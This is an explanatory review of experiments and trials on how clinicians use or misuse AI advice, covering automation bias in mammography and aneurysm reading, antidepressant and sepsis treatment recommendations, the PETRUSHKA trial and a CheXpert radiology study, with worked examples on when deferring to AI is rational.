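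The readers' median sensitivity on the 14 cancers the AI had missed fell from 71% (ten cancers) unaided to 39% (five or six) with AI. Their median specificity on the 14 false alarms rose from 21% to 39%, so they did better on these cases with wrong advice than with none.

One possible reason is that the system showed readers a score with each mark, and it marked any region that scored at least 10 on a scale from 0 to 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks, two scoring 35% and one 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall unaided, but only two did so with the AI. The analysis counts a low-scoring mark as a false alarm, but a reader may reasonably take the low score as reassurance. Bernstein's radiologists could not have interpreted the AI result this way, because they saw only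 "normal" or "abnormal" instead of a score, with a box around the suspicious region in one session.

Alternatively, the readers may simply have recalled fewer women in the second round, which would both lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Because the AI round always came second, the design cannot fully separate the effect of the advice from the effect of order.

False alarms mislead less experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without a commercial AI system. Where the system wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, the three least experienced radiologists were certain there was none in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. The three most experienced were certain there was none in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

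### Keeping the AI's answer on file

Bernstein and colleagues also told the radiologists in one session that the AI's results would stay on file, and in another that the results would be deleted. The results were identical in both sessions. Unnecessary scans on the wrongly flagged patients were more common when the results stayed on file (86.0% versus 80.5%, *p* = 0.03). Missed cancers were also more common (33.0% versus 26.7%), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

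The effect is small, since 5.5 points of 40 readings is about two readings. But saving an AI result doesn't change what it shows about the patient, so a radiologist who agrees with it more often when it is on file must be responding to something else. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing feels legally safer when a disagreement would be on record. Kim and colleagues' study did not vary whether results were saved, but two of its radiologists similarly said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for medicolegal reasons even if they doubted it. Nobody in either experiment could be sued over an answer, so the pressure may be greater in a hospital.

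In a third AI session, the results stayed on file and a box marked the suspicious region whenever the AI result was "abnormal". Radiologists missed 20.7% of the cancers in the four planted errors, down from 33.0%, although those X-rays had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved effort that the radiologists could then spend on the unmarked ones. But this session always came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

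### Anchoring, confirmatory search and reduced visual search

Anchoring is the tendency to keep a final judgement close to a starting figure or diagnosis. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, once alone and once with AI advice. With advice, their estimates moved moderately towards the AI's figure, and more so under time pressure. Some of that extra movement may have been sensible, because people's own estimates are less reliable when they are rushed, which gives them more reason to use advice.

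A suggestion can also lead a clinician into confirmatory search, which means looking for features that fit the proposed diagnosis and giving less attention to those that don't. Gaube and colleagues suggest that this may have happened in their experiment, where each wrong diagnosis came with plausible supporting findings, but they did not test for it. Wrong advice greatly reduced diagnostic accuracy on two X-rays designed around known blind spots, such as the area behind the heart and the tops of the lungs. A physician who has already found apparent support for a diagnosis has less reason to check these areas.

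The third mechanism is reduced visual search, in which clinicians search an image less thoroughly because software has already analyzed it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, connect it to research on people who supervise automated systems. They distinguish omission errors, in which a person misses something the system failed to flag, from commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong prompt, and attribute both largely to attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, affects experts as well as novices, and does not disappear with simple practice.

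Taib and colleagues' eye tracking offers some support. When readers looked at cancers the AI had missed, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that gaze changed only on cases where the AI was wrong. However, the difference is about one fixation every half minute, while the number of cancers found fell by almost half. Perhaps the lost fixation would often have landed on the cancer, but it seems at least as likely that readers saw many of these cancers and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them.

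A narrower search can work well if the AI's marks are usually in the right place. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms, half with cancer. With AI, the radiologists looked at less of the breast and spent longer on the region with the lesion, and their AUC rose.

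Reduced search does not explain every error, because radiologists sometimes abandon a correct answer they reached before seeing the AI's advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in which six breast radiologists received advice that the researchers had shifted by one BI-RADS category in 30% of cases. When the wrong advice came first, the radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 readings. When it came after they had read the mammogram themselves, they abandoned a correct answer for it in 61 of 180.

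### When following wrong advice is the better policy

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with residents in breast imaging, counted a resident as biased on any case where they chose the AI's wrong category or wrong recommendation for managing the patient.

Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a radiologist alone is right in 75. If the radiologist cannot tell which recommendations are wrong, always following the AI is the better policy because it produces 10 errors instead of 25. But all 10 errors would match the AI's wrong advice, so they would look like automation bias.

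Comparing against the radiologist's unaided performance does not solve this problem. If the radiologist's errors are independent of the AI's, the radiologist alone would get 7.5 of those ten cases right. Always following the AI lowers that to zero, a large harm from wrong advice, but raises the number of correct answers on the other 90 cases from 67.5 to 90, for a net gain of 15.

The AI's effect depends on how the radiologist handles disagreements. In this example, the two disagree in 30 of 100 cases, and the AI is right in 22.5 of them. A radiologist who has no way to tell which of those cases the AI got wrong would therefore be right three times as often by following it as by overriding it.

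A radiologist's confidence might help show when to override the AI. Suppose the radiologist feels certain in 10 of the 30 disagreements, and the AI is wrong in six of these but in only 1.5 of the other 20. The best policy is to override the AI in those ten cases and follow it in the rest, which gives 90 + 6 − 4 = 92 correct answers out of 100. A radiologist who always follows the AI relies on it too much, but gets only two fewer cases right. One who overrides it in ten disagreements chosen at random would, on average, correct 2.5 AI errors and reject 7.5 right answers, leaving 85 correct. Both this radiologist and the ideal one follow the AI in two-thirds of disagreements, so their scores differ only because they override it in different cases.

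Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) formalize this distinction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. Over-reliance means choosing it more often than an ideal decision-maker with the same information would. They divide the shortfall from the ideal decision-maker's performance into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. In the example, the radiologist who always follows the AI falls two cases short of the ideal, all from reliance loss, and the one who follows it at random falls seven short, all from discrimination loss.

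Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which lay people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. The participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, as the original researchers had suspected, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to accept the advice on, so telling such people to trust the AI less would not help them much.

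The same may be true of Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists. They chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the AI was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. With 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones, their overall accuracy was about 62%, whereas accepting every suggestion would have given them 70%. They rejected right advice about as often as they found the right category despite wrong advice, so they apparently had little ability to tell good suggestions from bad. The very experienced radiologists reached about 71%, just above the AI. All the radiologists also had grounds for confidence in the AI, because they had seen it make ten correct suggestions in a row. Someone who began with no idea of the system's accuracy and recognised all ten as correct would estimate it at 11/12, or 92%, using Laplace's rule of succession.

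With AI, the sensitivity of Kim and colleagues' least experienced readers rose from 69% to 100%. Their ratings also shifted towards the system's false alarms, and their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, although that drop could be due to chance. Whether they relied on the system too much depends on how many false alarms are acceptable for each additional aneurysm found. The readers thought that missing an aneurysm was far worse than raising a false alarm.

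To separate sensible from excessive reliance, an experiment therefore needs to record each clinician's own answer to the same case before the advice appears, preferably with a confidence rating. It also needs to include both right and wrong advice and give clinicians a fair chance to learn how accurate the AI is. The researchers can then work out which disagreements an ideal decision-maker would have resolved in the AI's favour. Aubreville's experiment meets some of these requirements. It found an overall improvement with AI and a 7% rate of reversals, counting only cases where wrong advice overturned an expert's correct independent judgement. Some of those reversals may still have been reasonable given what the experts knew at the time.

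Another way to isolate bias is to change something that carries no information about the patient. Bernstein's experiment did this by varying whether results were saved or deleted, so the small difference between those conditions is better evidence of an irrational influence than the much larger error rates in the same experiment.

### How planted error rates compare with those in use

| Experiment | Wrong advice | Source of the errors | Same cases read unaided? |
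|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | 2 of 8 (25%) | Written by human experts | No |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 (30%) | Invented for a simulated AI | No |
| Bernstein and colleagues | 12 of 90 (13%) | Invented for a simulated AI | Yes |
| Taib and colleagues | 28 of 60 (47%) | Selected from a commercial AI | Yes |

The overall rates understate how unusual these conditions are, because in screening an AI's negative results are wrong far less often than its positive results. Hall (2025) cites the vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe's figure that about 4 in 1,000 screening mammograms involve cancer. Suppose an AI finds 85% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women. Among 1,000 women, it would clear about 897, of whom 0.6 on average would have cancer, so about one negative result in 1,500 would be wrong. It would flag about 103 women, of whom only three or four would have cancer. In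 Taib and colleagues' set, by contrast, 14 of the AI's 20 negative results were wrong, while most of its positive results were right.

Real screening data show the same asymmetry. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, ran a commercial AI on more than 30,000 mammographic examinations. Its negative results were about as reliable as the radiologists', but it raised more false alarms (Imaging Technology News, 2025). The team concluded that radiologists can likely trust its low-risk results in an annual screening programme (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). A participant in Taib and colleagues' test who trusted low-risk results in this way would have done badly on the cancers the AI missed, though such trust would be reasonable in a clinic.

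Rarer AI errors harm fewer patients, but each one may be harder to catch. Wolfe notes that people miss more targets when targets are rare, and a clinician who has seen a thousand correct reassurances from an AI has little reason to doubt the next. Each error could therefore do more harm in practice than in these experiments, where the AI is wrong far more often.

Suppose the AI in the example misses 0.6 cancers per 1,000 women, and its failure to mark them lowers readers' sensitivity on those cancers by 32 percentage points, as in Taib and colleagues' experiment. Readers would then miss roughly 0.2 more cancers per 1,000 women. To offset this, the AI's marks would have to raise readers' sensitivity on the 3.4 cancers it does find by about 6 percentage points.

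## Experiments and trials on treatment choice, beginning with antidepressants

In the imaging experiments, researchers could tell when the advice was wrong, because a patient either had cancer or did not. Treatment advice is harder to judge, because several drugs may be reasonable for the same patient and no one learns how the rejected ones would have worked. Suppose a model recommends mirtazapine for a patient with depression, the doctor overrides it and prescribes sertraline, and the patient recovers in three months. The patient might have recovered in one month on mirtazapine, or in three months on no drug, so the recovery does not show that the doctor was right to override.

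Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, point out that doctors also revise treatment as they go, so a patient's outcome reflects a series of decisions. Treatment advice also often has several parts, unlike a radiologist's yes-or-no decision to recall a patient. A doctor can accept the drug but change the dose, or agree with both but wait two hours.

Some researchers therefore ask experts to rate the options. Others measure how much advice changes a prescription, without judging whether the change was good. A randomised trial in real patients can show whether they do better on average when their doctors have the advice, but it cannot show which individual overrides were right.

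### An experiment with 220 prescribers

Jacobs and colleagues used expert ratings. They recruited 220 US clinicians online over two days in August 2019, including 195 psychiatrists and 18 primary care clinicians. The participants had prescribed antidepressants for a median of ten years.

Each clinician chose a drug in 17 scenarios, all based on five patient vignettes. Five scenarios, one for each vignette, came without advice. The other 12 came with recommendations that the researchers had written and presented as the output of machine-learning models. Eight were right and four were wrong. The researchers also varied the explanation:

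- no explanation
- a placebo, which stated only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes
- a feature-based explanation, which listed four items in the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction
- a heuristic-based explanation, which gave relevant prescribing rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia

The five psychopharmacologists, who had practised for 26 years on average, rated the 24 drugs for each vignette as a worst (0), fair (0.5) or best (1) choice. Each clinician's score was the panel's most common rating for the drug that clinician chose. The drug at the top of the simulated model's list was rated 1 when the advice was right and 0 when it was wrong, so the model scored 8/12, or 0.667.

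| Who decided | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, unaided | 0.357 | 0.333–0.381 |
| Clinicians with right advice | 0.384 | 0.365–0.403 |
| Clinicians with wrong advice | 0.299 | 0.275–0.322 |
| Clinicians, all advice combined | 0.356 | 0.340–0.371 |
| Simulated model alone | 0.667 | set by design |

Wrong advice lowered the score by 0.058, which was statistically significant. Right advice raised it by 0.027, which could be due to chance. The advice would therefore have to be right about 68% of the time to break even ((0.357 − 0.299) / (0.384 − 0.299) ≈ 0.68). The simulated model was right 67% of the time, just below this threshold, so the advice produced no net gain.

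The threshold is imprecise. If the true effect of right advice is to raise the score by 0.06, about the largest effect consistent with the data, a model would need to be right only 49% of the time. If the true effect is zero, even a perfect model would not raise the score.

### Too much reliance or too little

By the panel's standard, the clinicians' larger failure was giving the advice too little weight, although Jacobs and colleagues present the result as a warning about overreliance. The clinicians mostly kept to their own choices. If they had accepted right advice every time, their score would have risen from 0.357 to 1, and they achieved about 4% of that gain. Wrong advice lowered their score by about 16% of the 0.357 they would have lost by always accepting it. A clinician who took the top drug in every scenario would have scored almost twice as well as the average participant.

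The clinicians had good reason to be cautious, however. The researchers labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model so that participants would not form a general view of accuracy. This kept the scenarios comparable but prevented participants from learning that the top drug was right two times in three. A psychiatrist with ten years' experience and no information about a model's record may reasonably prefer their own judgement. A clinic, by contrast, would use one tool for months, so its doctors could learn something about how reliable it was.

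The panel's standard is also open to question. A clinician who always chose a drug that the panel considered fair would have scored 0.5. The unaided average was 0.357, so at least 29% of the choices must have been drugs that the panel put in its lowest category. The participants may prescribe badly, or the five experts, all from the northeastern United States, may have held views that many competent psychiatrists don't share. Using the most common rating also hides disagreement within the panel. A drug that three experts call a worst choice and two call a best choice scores 0, the same as a drug that all five reject.

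To create the wrong advice, Jacobs and colleagues replaced only the top drug in the list of five. The panel considered the other four reasonable, so a clinician who distrusted the first drug could have picked the second. The experiment therefore probably understates the harm from a list in which every drug is wrong.

The study used only five vignettes, so each clinician saw the same patient three or four times on average, with a new name and age. Clinicians who recognised a case may have repeated their earlier answer regardless of the advice, which would make the advice look less influential than it is. The vignettes also left out drug combinations, non-drug treatments and any conversation with the patient.

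### Explanations and familiarity with machine learning

| Explanation | Score with right advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Heuristic-based | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored lowest when wrong advice came with a feature-based explanation, the only type of explanation for which the drop from the unaided score was statistically significant. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that a short list of features is easy to accept because it contains so little to check. That may be true, but although none of the explanations protected clinicians from wrong advice, the study does not establish that the feature-based one made its effect worse. Clinicians given wrong advice scored 0.262 with the feature-based explanation and 0.298 with no explanation, and the confidence intervals overlap widely (0.214–0.310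 and 0.250–0.345).

The clinicians didn't notice the effect on their own decisions. Their average confidence was 3.67 out of 5 unaided, 3.65 with right advice and 3.62 with wrong advice. They rated right advice as only slightly more helpful than wrong advice (3.52 versus 3.40).

Clinicians who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, while those who were "extremely familiar" with it did so only 5% of the time. The more familiar clinicians also felt more confident, chose worse drugs and rated the advice as more useful, which makes distrust of the technology a less likely explanation. Careless answering could produce the same pattern, since picking at random from 24 drugs would match the recommendation about 4% of the time. It is a real possibility in a survey that recruited through social media and paid each participant with a $20 gift card.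 In addition, 44% of the sample described themselves as very or extremely familiar with machine learning, which seems high for psychiatrists in 2019. If some of them answered carelessly, the experiment understates how much advice influences clinicians who are paying attention.

### What primary care clinicians asked for

Several of the same researchers then asked clinicians what kind of tool they would use. *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions* (Jacobs, He and colleagues, 2021) describes two rounds of interviews and design work with 14 primary care clinicians. The clinicians commented on a prototype that showed predictions for a made-up patient, the features behind those predictions and rules for choosing between drugs.

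Many clinicians knew little about antidepressants outside the most common class, and they wanted help mainly when a first drug had failed. They also described choosing an antidepressant together with the patient, whereas the experiment had treated the choice as the clinician's alone. They thought they could show patients the tool's side-effect information on screen.

The clinicians did not want to decide whether to trust the tool each time they used it. A US primary care appointment lasts about 20 minutes on average, which leaves little time to study an explanation. The researchers therefore recommend showing explanations only on request and focusing them on why a recommendation departs from standard care, which would direct doctors' attention to cases where they might override the tool. The interviews recorded what clinicians said they wanted and did not test whether this design would improve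 their prescribing.

### Advice about doses in intensive care

The main experiments on treatment advice outside psychiatry concern sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) but disagree about how much of each to give and when.

Most of these experiments use a model called the AI Clinician or a close copy of it. The model sorts patients into 750 states according to measurements such as blood pressure and laboratory results. For each state, it chooses one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, based on which treatments preceded survival in past patients. It repeats this every four hours.

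Nobody can calculate this model's accuracy directly, so its developers estimated its value from old records by giving more weight to patients whose doctors did what the model would have recommended. Suppose doctors gave fluids to 80 of 100 similar patients, of whom 60 survived (75%), and vasopressors to the other 20, of whom 18 survived (90%). A model that recommends vasopressors for everyone then gets an estimated survival rate of 90%. That estimate is correct only if the 20 patients were as sick as the other 80. If doctors chose vasopressors for patients who were already more likely to survive, the estimate is too high.

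In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) measured only how doses changed, not whether the doctors or the AI were right. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and vasopressor doses for patients taken from hospital records. Depending on the case, doctors saw no advice, the range of doses that other doctors had given similar patients, the AI's recommended dose, or that recommendation with the five features that had contributed most to it.

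When doctors saw the AI's recommendation, their fluid doses differed from the doses chosen without advice by an average of 90 ml per hour. Adding an explanation did not increase the difference, which was then 85 ml per hour. Both effects were statistically significant. When doctors saw other doctors' doses, the difference was 70 ml per hour, which was not significant. The measure counts differences in either direction, so ordinary disagreement between doctors also produces a positive number. Given the 70 ml difference, much of the 90 ml was probably disagreement of this kind, and the AI's own influence was probably smaller.

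Doctors who said the explanations were useful did not follow the explained recommendations more closely, and those with a favourable attitude to AI did not agree with it more closely either. These findings are a reason for caution about any design based mainly on what clinicians say they want, including the primary care prototype.

Sivaraman and colleagues instead asked 24 intensive care doctors and other clinicians to think aloud as they made treatment decisions in four real cases. The clinicians had no AI advice in the first case, then received it with progressively more explanation in the other three. The researchers chose cases where the model's advice differed from what most clinicians had done.

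Clinicians chose the same combination as the AI 42% of the time when they saw its advice, compared with 33% when they did not. Each condition had 24 decisions, so the difference was two decisions. Agreement with the senior physicians' usual choice fell more, from 63% without the advice to 50% with it. However, only six of the 36 aided decisions that differed from the senior physicians' choice fully matched the AI's. The advice apparently made some clinicians doubt the usual choice without persuading them to adopt the AI's.

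The recordings help explain this. Seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout, three accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, and two accepted at least part of every recommendation. The other 12 did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. For example, one agreed that a patient might need a vasopressor but would first give fluids and wait a couple of hours to see whether they worked. Such compromises may be good medicine, but they can't be classified simply as following or overriding the AI. They can also produce a treatment that the clinician would not have chosen alone and the model would not have recommended, and whose effect nobody has estimated.

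Clinicians often had sound reasons for not following the advice. Eleven of the 24 said they would examine the patient again before deciding, for instance by using ultrasound or by raising the patient's legs to see whether blood pressure responded. The model had no access to these results. Some of its doses also made little clinical sense. Its middle fluid dose was just 75 ml over four hours, which one participant compared to "sprinkling water on her". The dose was this small because the model had grouped doses by how often they appeared in the records.

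Other objections were less conclusive. Eight clinicians expected the AI to follow the guidelines, which call for fluids before vasopressors, and one who saw it recommend a vasopressor said, "I'm rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI." Yet some evidence favours giving vasopressors earlier, and a model that always agrees with the guidelines adds little to them. A treatment model looks most mistaken in the same cases where it could improve on current practice. To tell whether it is right, a clinician needs evidence from outside the case, such as a trial showing that patients do better when doctors follow the model.

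A larger experiment tested whether doctors can improve on weak advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first evaluated an AI system on the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall, but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then asked 228 US critical care physicians to make six complex decisions with this imperfect advice.

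Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions. They would have done so in only 31.8% if they had always followed the AI, so their overrides added a net 24.5 percentage points, a much better result than the antidepressant prescribers achieved. Physicians given less prescriptive advice did worse, at 42.9%. Sivaraman and colleagues think a definite recommendation, even a poor one, prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment. The comparison with the AI alone shows that physicians filtered out bad advice, but not that they did better than they would have with no advice.

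Researchers can also score treatment advice only by whether it is dangerous, which is easier to agree on than the best dose. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a simulation in which physicians examined mannequins representing six patients with sepsis and received safe or unsafe AI recommendations. In a pilot of the cases, doctors agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, which also used six scenarios, physicians given the same information prescribed widely different doses before they saw any advice. They changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the AI's recommendation. Physicians whose first dose was far from the average were not significantly more likely to accept an unsafe recommendation.

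### PETRUSHKA, a trial in patients with depression

None of these experiments shows whether patients benefit. A trial of an antidepressant tool called PETRUSHKA measured whether patients kept taking the drug, which is close to what the imaginary models in the Jacobs experiment were supposed to predict.

*Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* (Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers built the tool using the records of 187,757 patients in England who took fluoxetine and data on about 40,000 participants in 130 drug trials. The tool first predicts how severe a patient's symptoms would be after eight weeks on fluoxetine. It then adjusts this prediction for each other drug, using the trial data to estimate how that drug's effect differs from fluoxetine's. If it predicts a symptom score of 12 on fluoxetine and estimates that another drug does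 1.5 points better for this kind of patient, the prediction for that drug is 10.5. The tool uses similar calculations to estimate the patient's chances of stopping each drug and of having each side effect.

The tool combines these predictions into a single score from 0 to 1. Symptom relief, the chance of stopping and side effects each count for a third, and the patient divides the side-effect third between particular side effects. Suppose two drugs both score 0.6 on symptom relief and 0.6 on the chance of stopping. The first scores 0.2 for avoiding weight gain and 0.9 for avoiding sexual problems, while the second scores 0.9 and 0.3. If the patient cares only about weight, the second drug scores higher overall, at 0.70 to 0.47, but if the patient cares only about sexual problems, the first does, at 0.70 to 0.50.

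During the appointment, the clinician can first exclude drugs made unsuitable by the patient's medical history or other medicines. The patient then chooses which side effects matter most. The tool shows them both three drugs, with the strength of each recommendation and the predicted risk of the chosen side effects. It shows a drug's name only after they have selected it.

*A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder* (Cipriani, Barros Parron Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) randomised 540 adults at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK to the PETRUSHKA decision-support system or usual care. The main analysis included 493 of the participants.

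| Outcome | PETRUSHKA | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped the prescribed drug within 8 weeks | 41 of 241 (17%) | 69 of 252 (27%) |
| Stopped because of side effects within 8 weeks | 22 of 241 (9%) | 39 of 252 (16%) |
| Depression score at 24 weeks (0–27, lower is better) | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| Anxiety score at 24 weeks (0–21, lower is better) | 4.6 | 5.8 |

About one in ten patients therefore kept taking a drug they would have stopped under usual care. After adjustment, the relative risk of stopping was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.88).

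Most antidepressants need several weeks to work, so patients who stop early often haven't given the drug enough time, but switching can be the right decision when a drug isn't working. Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) reports that 15 patients in the PETRUSHKA group and 27 in usual care had switched to another antidepressant by eight weeks.

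The evidence on symptoms is weaker. Patients' own ratings did not differ significantly between the groups at eight weeks, and the 24-week depression scores came from only 258 patients, about half of those eligible. Patients also knew whether the tool had helped choose their drug, which may have affected their ratings. Psychiatric News' *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (2026) reports that psychiatric assessors who did not know which group a patient was in found no significant difference in symptoms at 8 or 24 weeks.

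The trial report and an accompanying editorial both suggest that the tool is less useful to psychiatrists, who know more about the available drugs. But the trial included far too few patients under psychiatrists to show whether the tool helps psychiatrists, has no effect or does harm. In primary care, 36 of 226 patients stopped their drug with PETRUSHKA and 66 of 234 without it. Subtracting these from the trial totals leaves 33 patients under psychiatrists. Of these, 5 of 15 stopped with the tool and 3 of 18 without it.

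A smaller trial did test AI advice with specialists' patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Depression Medication Enhancement* (2025) randomised clinicians to work with or without a tool that predicted each patient's chance of remission on different antidepressants. Of the 61 patients analysed, 12 (28.6%) whose clinicians had the tool recovered fully, compared with none in the control group. The patients and the people rating their symptoms did not know which clinicians had the tool, an advantage over PETRUSHKA. The result is encouraging but does not settle the question, because the control group had only about 19 patients and the reported significance test treats patients as independent even though several may have shared a clinician.

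### Why a shared tool might succeed where vignette advice did not

Patients give PETRUSHKA information that a prescriber may not have. A doctor can usually judge a drug's risks from training, but cannot know how much a particular patient would mind gaining weight unless somebody asks. The vignettes contained only facts that psychiatrists could interpret themselves, so the advice had less to add.

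The trial also gave clinicians less room to reject advice. Those in the Jacobs experiment could ignore the list, and mostly did. Clinicians using PETRUSHKA applied their own knowledge before the ranking, to exclude unsuitable drugs, and then chose with the patient from the three that remained. Hiding the names until the choice was made probably reduced the preference for familiar drugs. Prescriptions changed a great deal as a result. Psychiatric News reports that 52% of patients in usual care received sertraline, while 81% of the PETRUSHKA group received mirtazapine, escitalopram or vortioxetine.

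This concentration on three drugs suggests another explanation, in which personalisation matters less. The tool applies the same odds ratios between drugs to every patient when it estimates the chance of stopping treatment, so the drugs rank in the same order on this measure for everyone, even though some patients are more likely than others to stop any drug. If the tool mainly moved patients from sertraline to drugs that are generally better tolerated, a simple rule favouring those drugs might have achieved much of the benefit.

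The conversation itself may also have helped. According to the trial's ISRCTN registry entry, doctors in the usual-care group would prescribe on clinical judgement alone, while patients in the other group rated side effects and saw a shortlist. People may persist with a drug because they helped to choose it, or because they expected its side effects. In an HCPLive interview, *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD*, Cipriani acknowledged that the trial cannot separate the effect of better drug matching from the effect of involving patients.

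According to the trial report, quoted by Gratzer (2026) in a newsletter on psychiatric research, the trial was not double-blind because a placebo version of the tool would have recommended drugs at random, which could have harmed patients. A factorial trial, which Cipriani mentions as an alternative, could avoid this. Researchers could ask half the patients about their preferences and independently give half the doctors the model's predictions, while doctors without the predictions prescribed as usual. If patients did equally well with the questions alone, doctors would have little reason to defer to the model's ranking. If the predictions alone helped patients, doctors would have reason to take the ranking seriously even when it conflicts with their habits. Cipriani told HCPLive that the team is designing a double-blind study to find out which part of the tool works.

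## How 227 radiologists combined AI predictions with their own judgement

A record of whether a clinician followed the advice doesn't show how much the advice changed their judgement. A radiologist whose suspicion of pneumonia rises from 5% to 45% may still write "no pneumonia", while a rise from 49% to 51% may change the report. Agarwal and colleagues asked radiologists for probabilities, with and without an AI prediction, and then calculated the probability that the combined evidence justified. Comparing the radiologists' answers with the calculated probabilities gives an estimate of how much weight they put on the AI, and suggests why an accurate model failed to make them more accurate.

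### The experiment

The radiologists saw chest X-rays under four conditions: alone, with an AI prediction, with the clinical history, or with both. The clinical history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. This two-by-two design let the researchers measure the effects of the AI prediction and the history separately, and test whether one changes the effect of the other.

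For each possible finding, radiologists moved a slider to give the probability that it was present. Unless they had ruled the finding out, they also decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up.

The 324 patients came from Stanford University's healthcare system. The AI was CheXpert, a research model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. It gives a probability for each finding. The five specialists who supplied the reference standard worked at Mount Sinai and saw both the image and the patient's history, which made the standard harder to match for a model that uses only the image.

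The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity and cardiomediastinal abnormality (a problem with the heart or the centre of the chest). In about 15% of the judgements on these two findings, the finding was present by the panel's standard.

The researchers ran three versions of the experiment, each with a different weakness.

| Design | Radiologists | What each radiologist read | Main weakness |
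|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 different patients, 15 in each condition | Nobody read the same patient with and without AI |
| 2 | 33 | The same 60 patients in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart | Radiologists might remember earlier readings |
| 3 | 35 | The same 50 patients, first without AI and then with it | A second look could change the answer by itself |

Memory does not seem to have mattered much in design 2. Radiologists moved towards the AI's prediction when they could see it, but having seen it in an earlier session had no detectable effect on their later answers.

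Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read images remotely for US hospitals, and those in design 2 worked for VinMec, a Vietnamese hospital group. About 60% had used AI tools before. The participants read a summary of CheXpert's accuracy, studied 50 example X-rays with its predictions and had to pass a short test. The test included a question on whether the AI used the clinical history, so those who passed knew that it used only the image.

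The participants apparently tried about as hard as they would have with real patients, since they were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays. Offering some participants a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

### An accurate model and no average gain

CheXpert had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Most of them would have agreed with the panel more closely if they had copied the AI. A formula that best combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's unaided probability reached 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained information that the AI's predictions lacked.

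When radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their own probabilities were 18.3% closer to those predictions on average, but their accuracy did not improve. Agarwal and colleagues measured error as the distance between the radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict, so a radiologist who gave a 30% probability to a finding the panel judged absent was off by 30 points. With the X-ray alone, the average error was 22.6 points. Adding the AI's predictions changed it by +0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.4, which rules out an average improvement of much more than half a point.

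Clinical history, which consisted of a few lines of notes and some laboratory results, reduced the radiologists' error by 0.9 points, or 4.0%, a statistically significant effect. It helped about equally with and without the AI. It also reduced error more than the AI's predictions did, even though the AI outperformed most of the radiologists.

Seeing the AI's predictions had no effect on radiologists' accuracy on average, because it helped in some cases and hurt in others. It made radiologists more accurate when the AI put the probability of a finding below 20%, but less accurate when the probability was between about 20% and 60%. In that middle range, they also made more wrong decisions about follow-up. Too few patients had predictions above 80% to say much about confident positive results.

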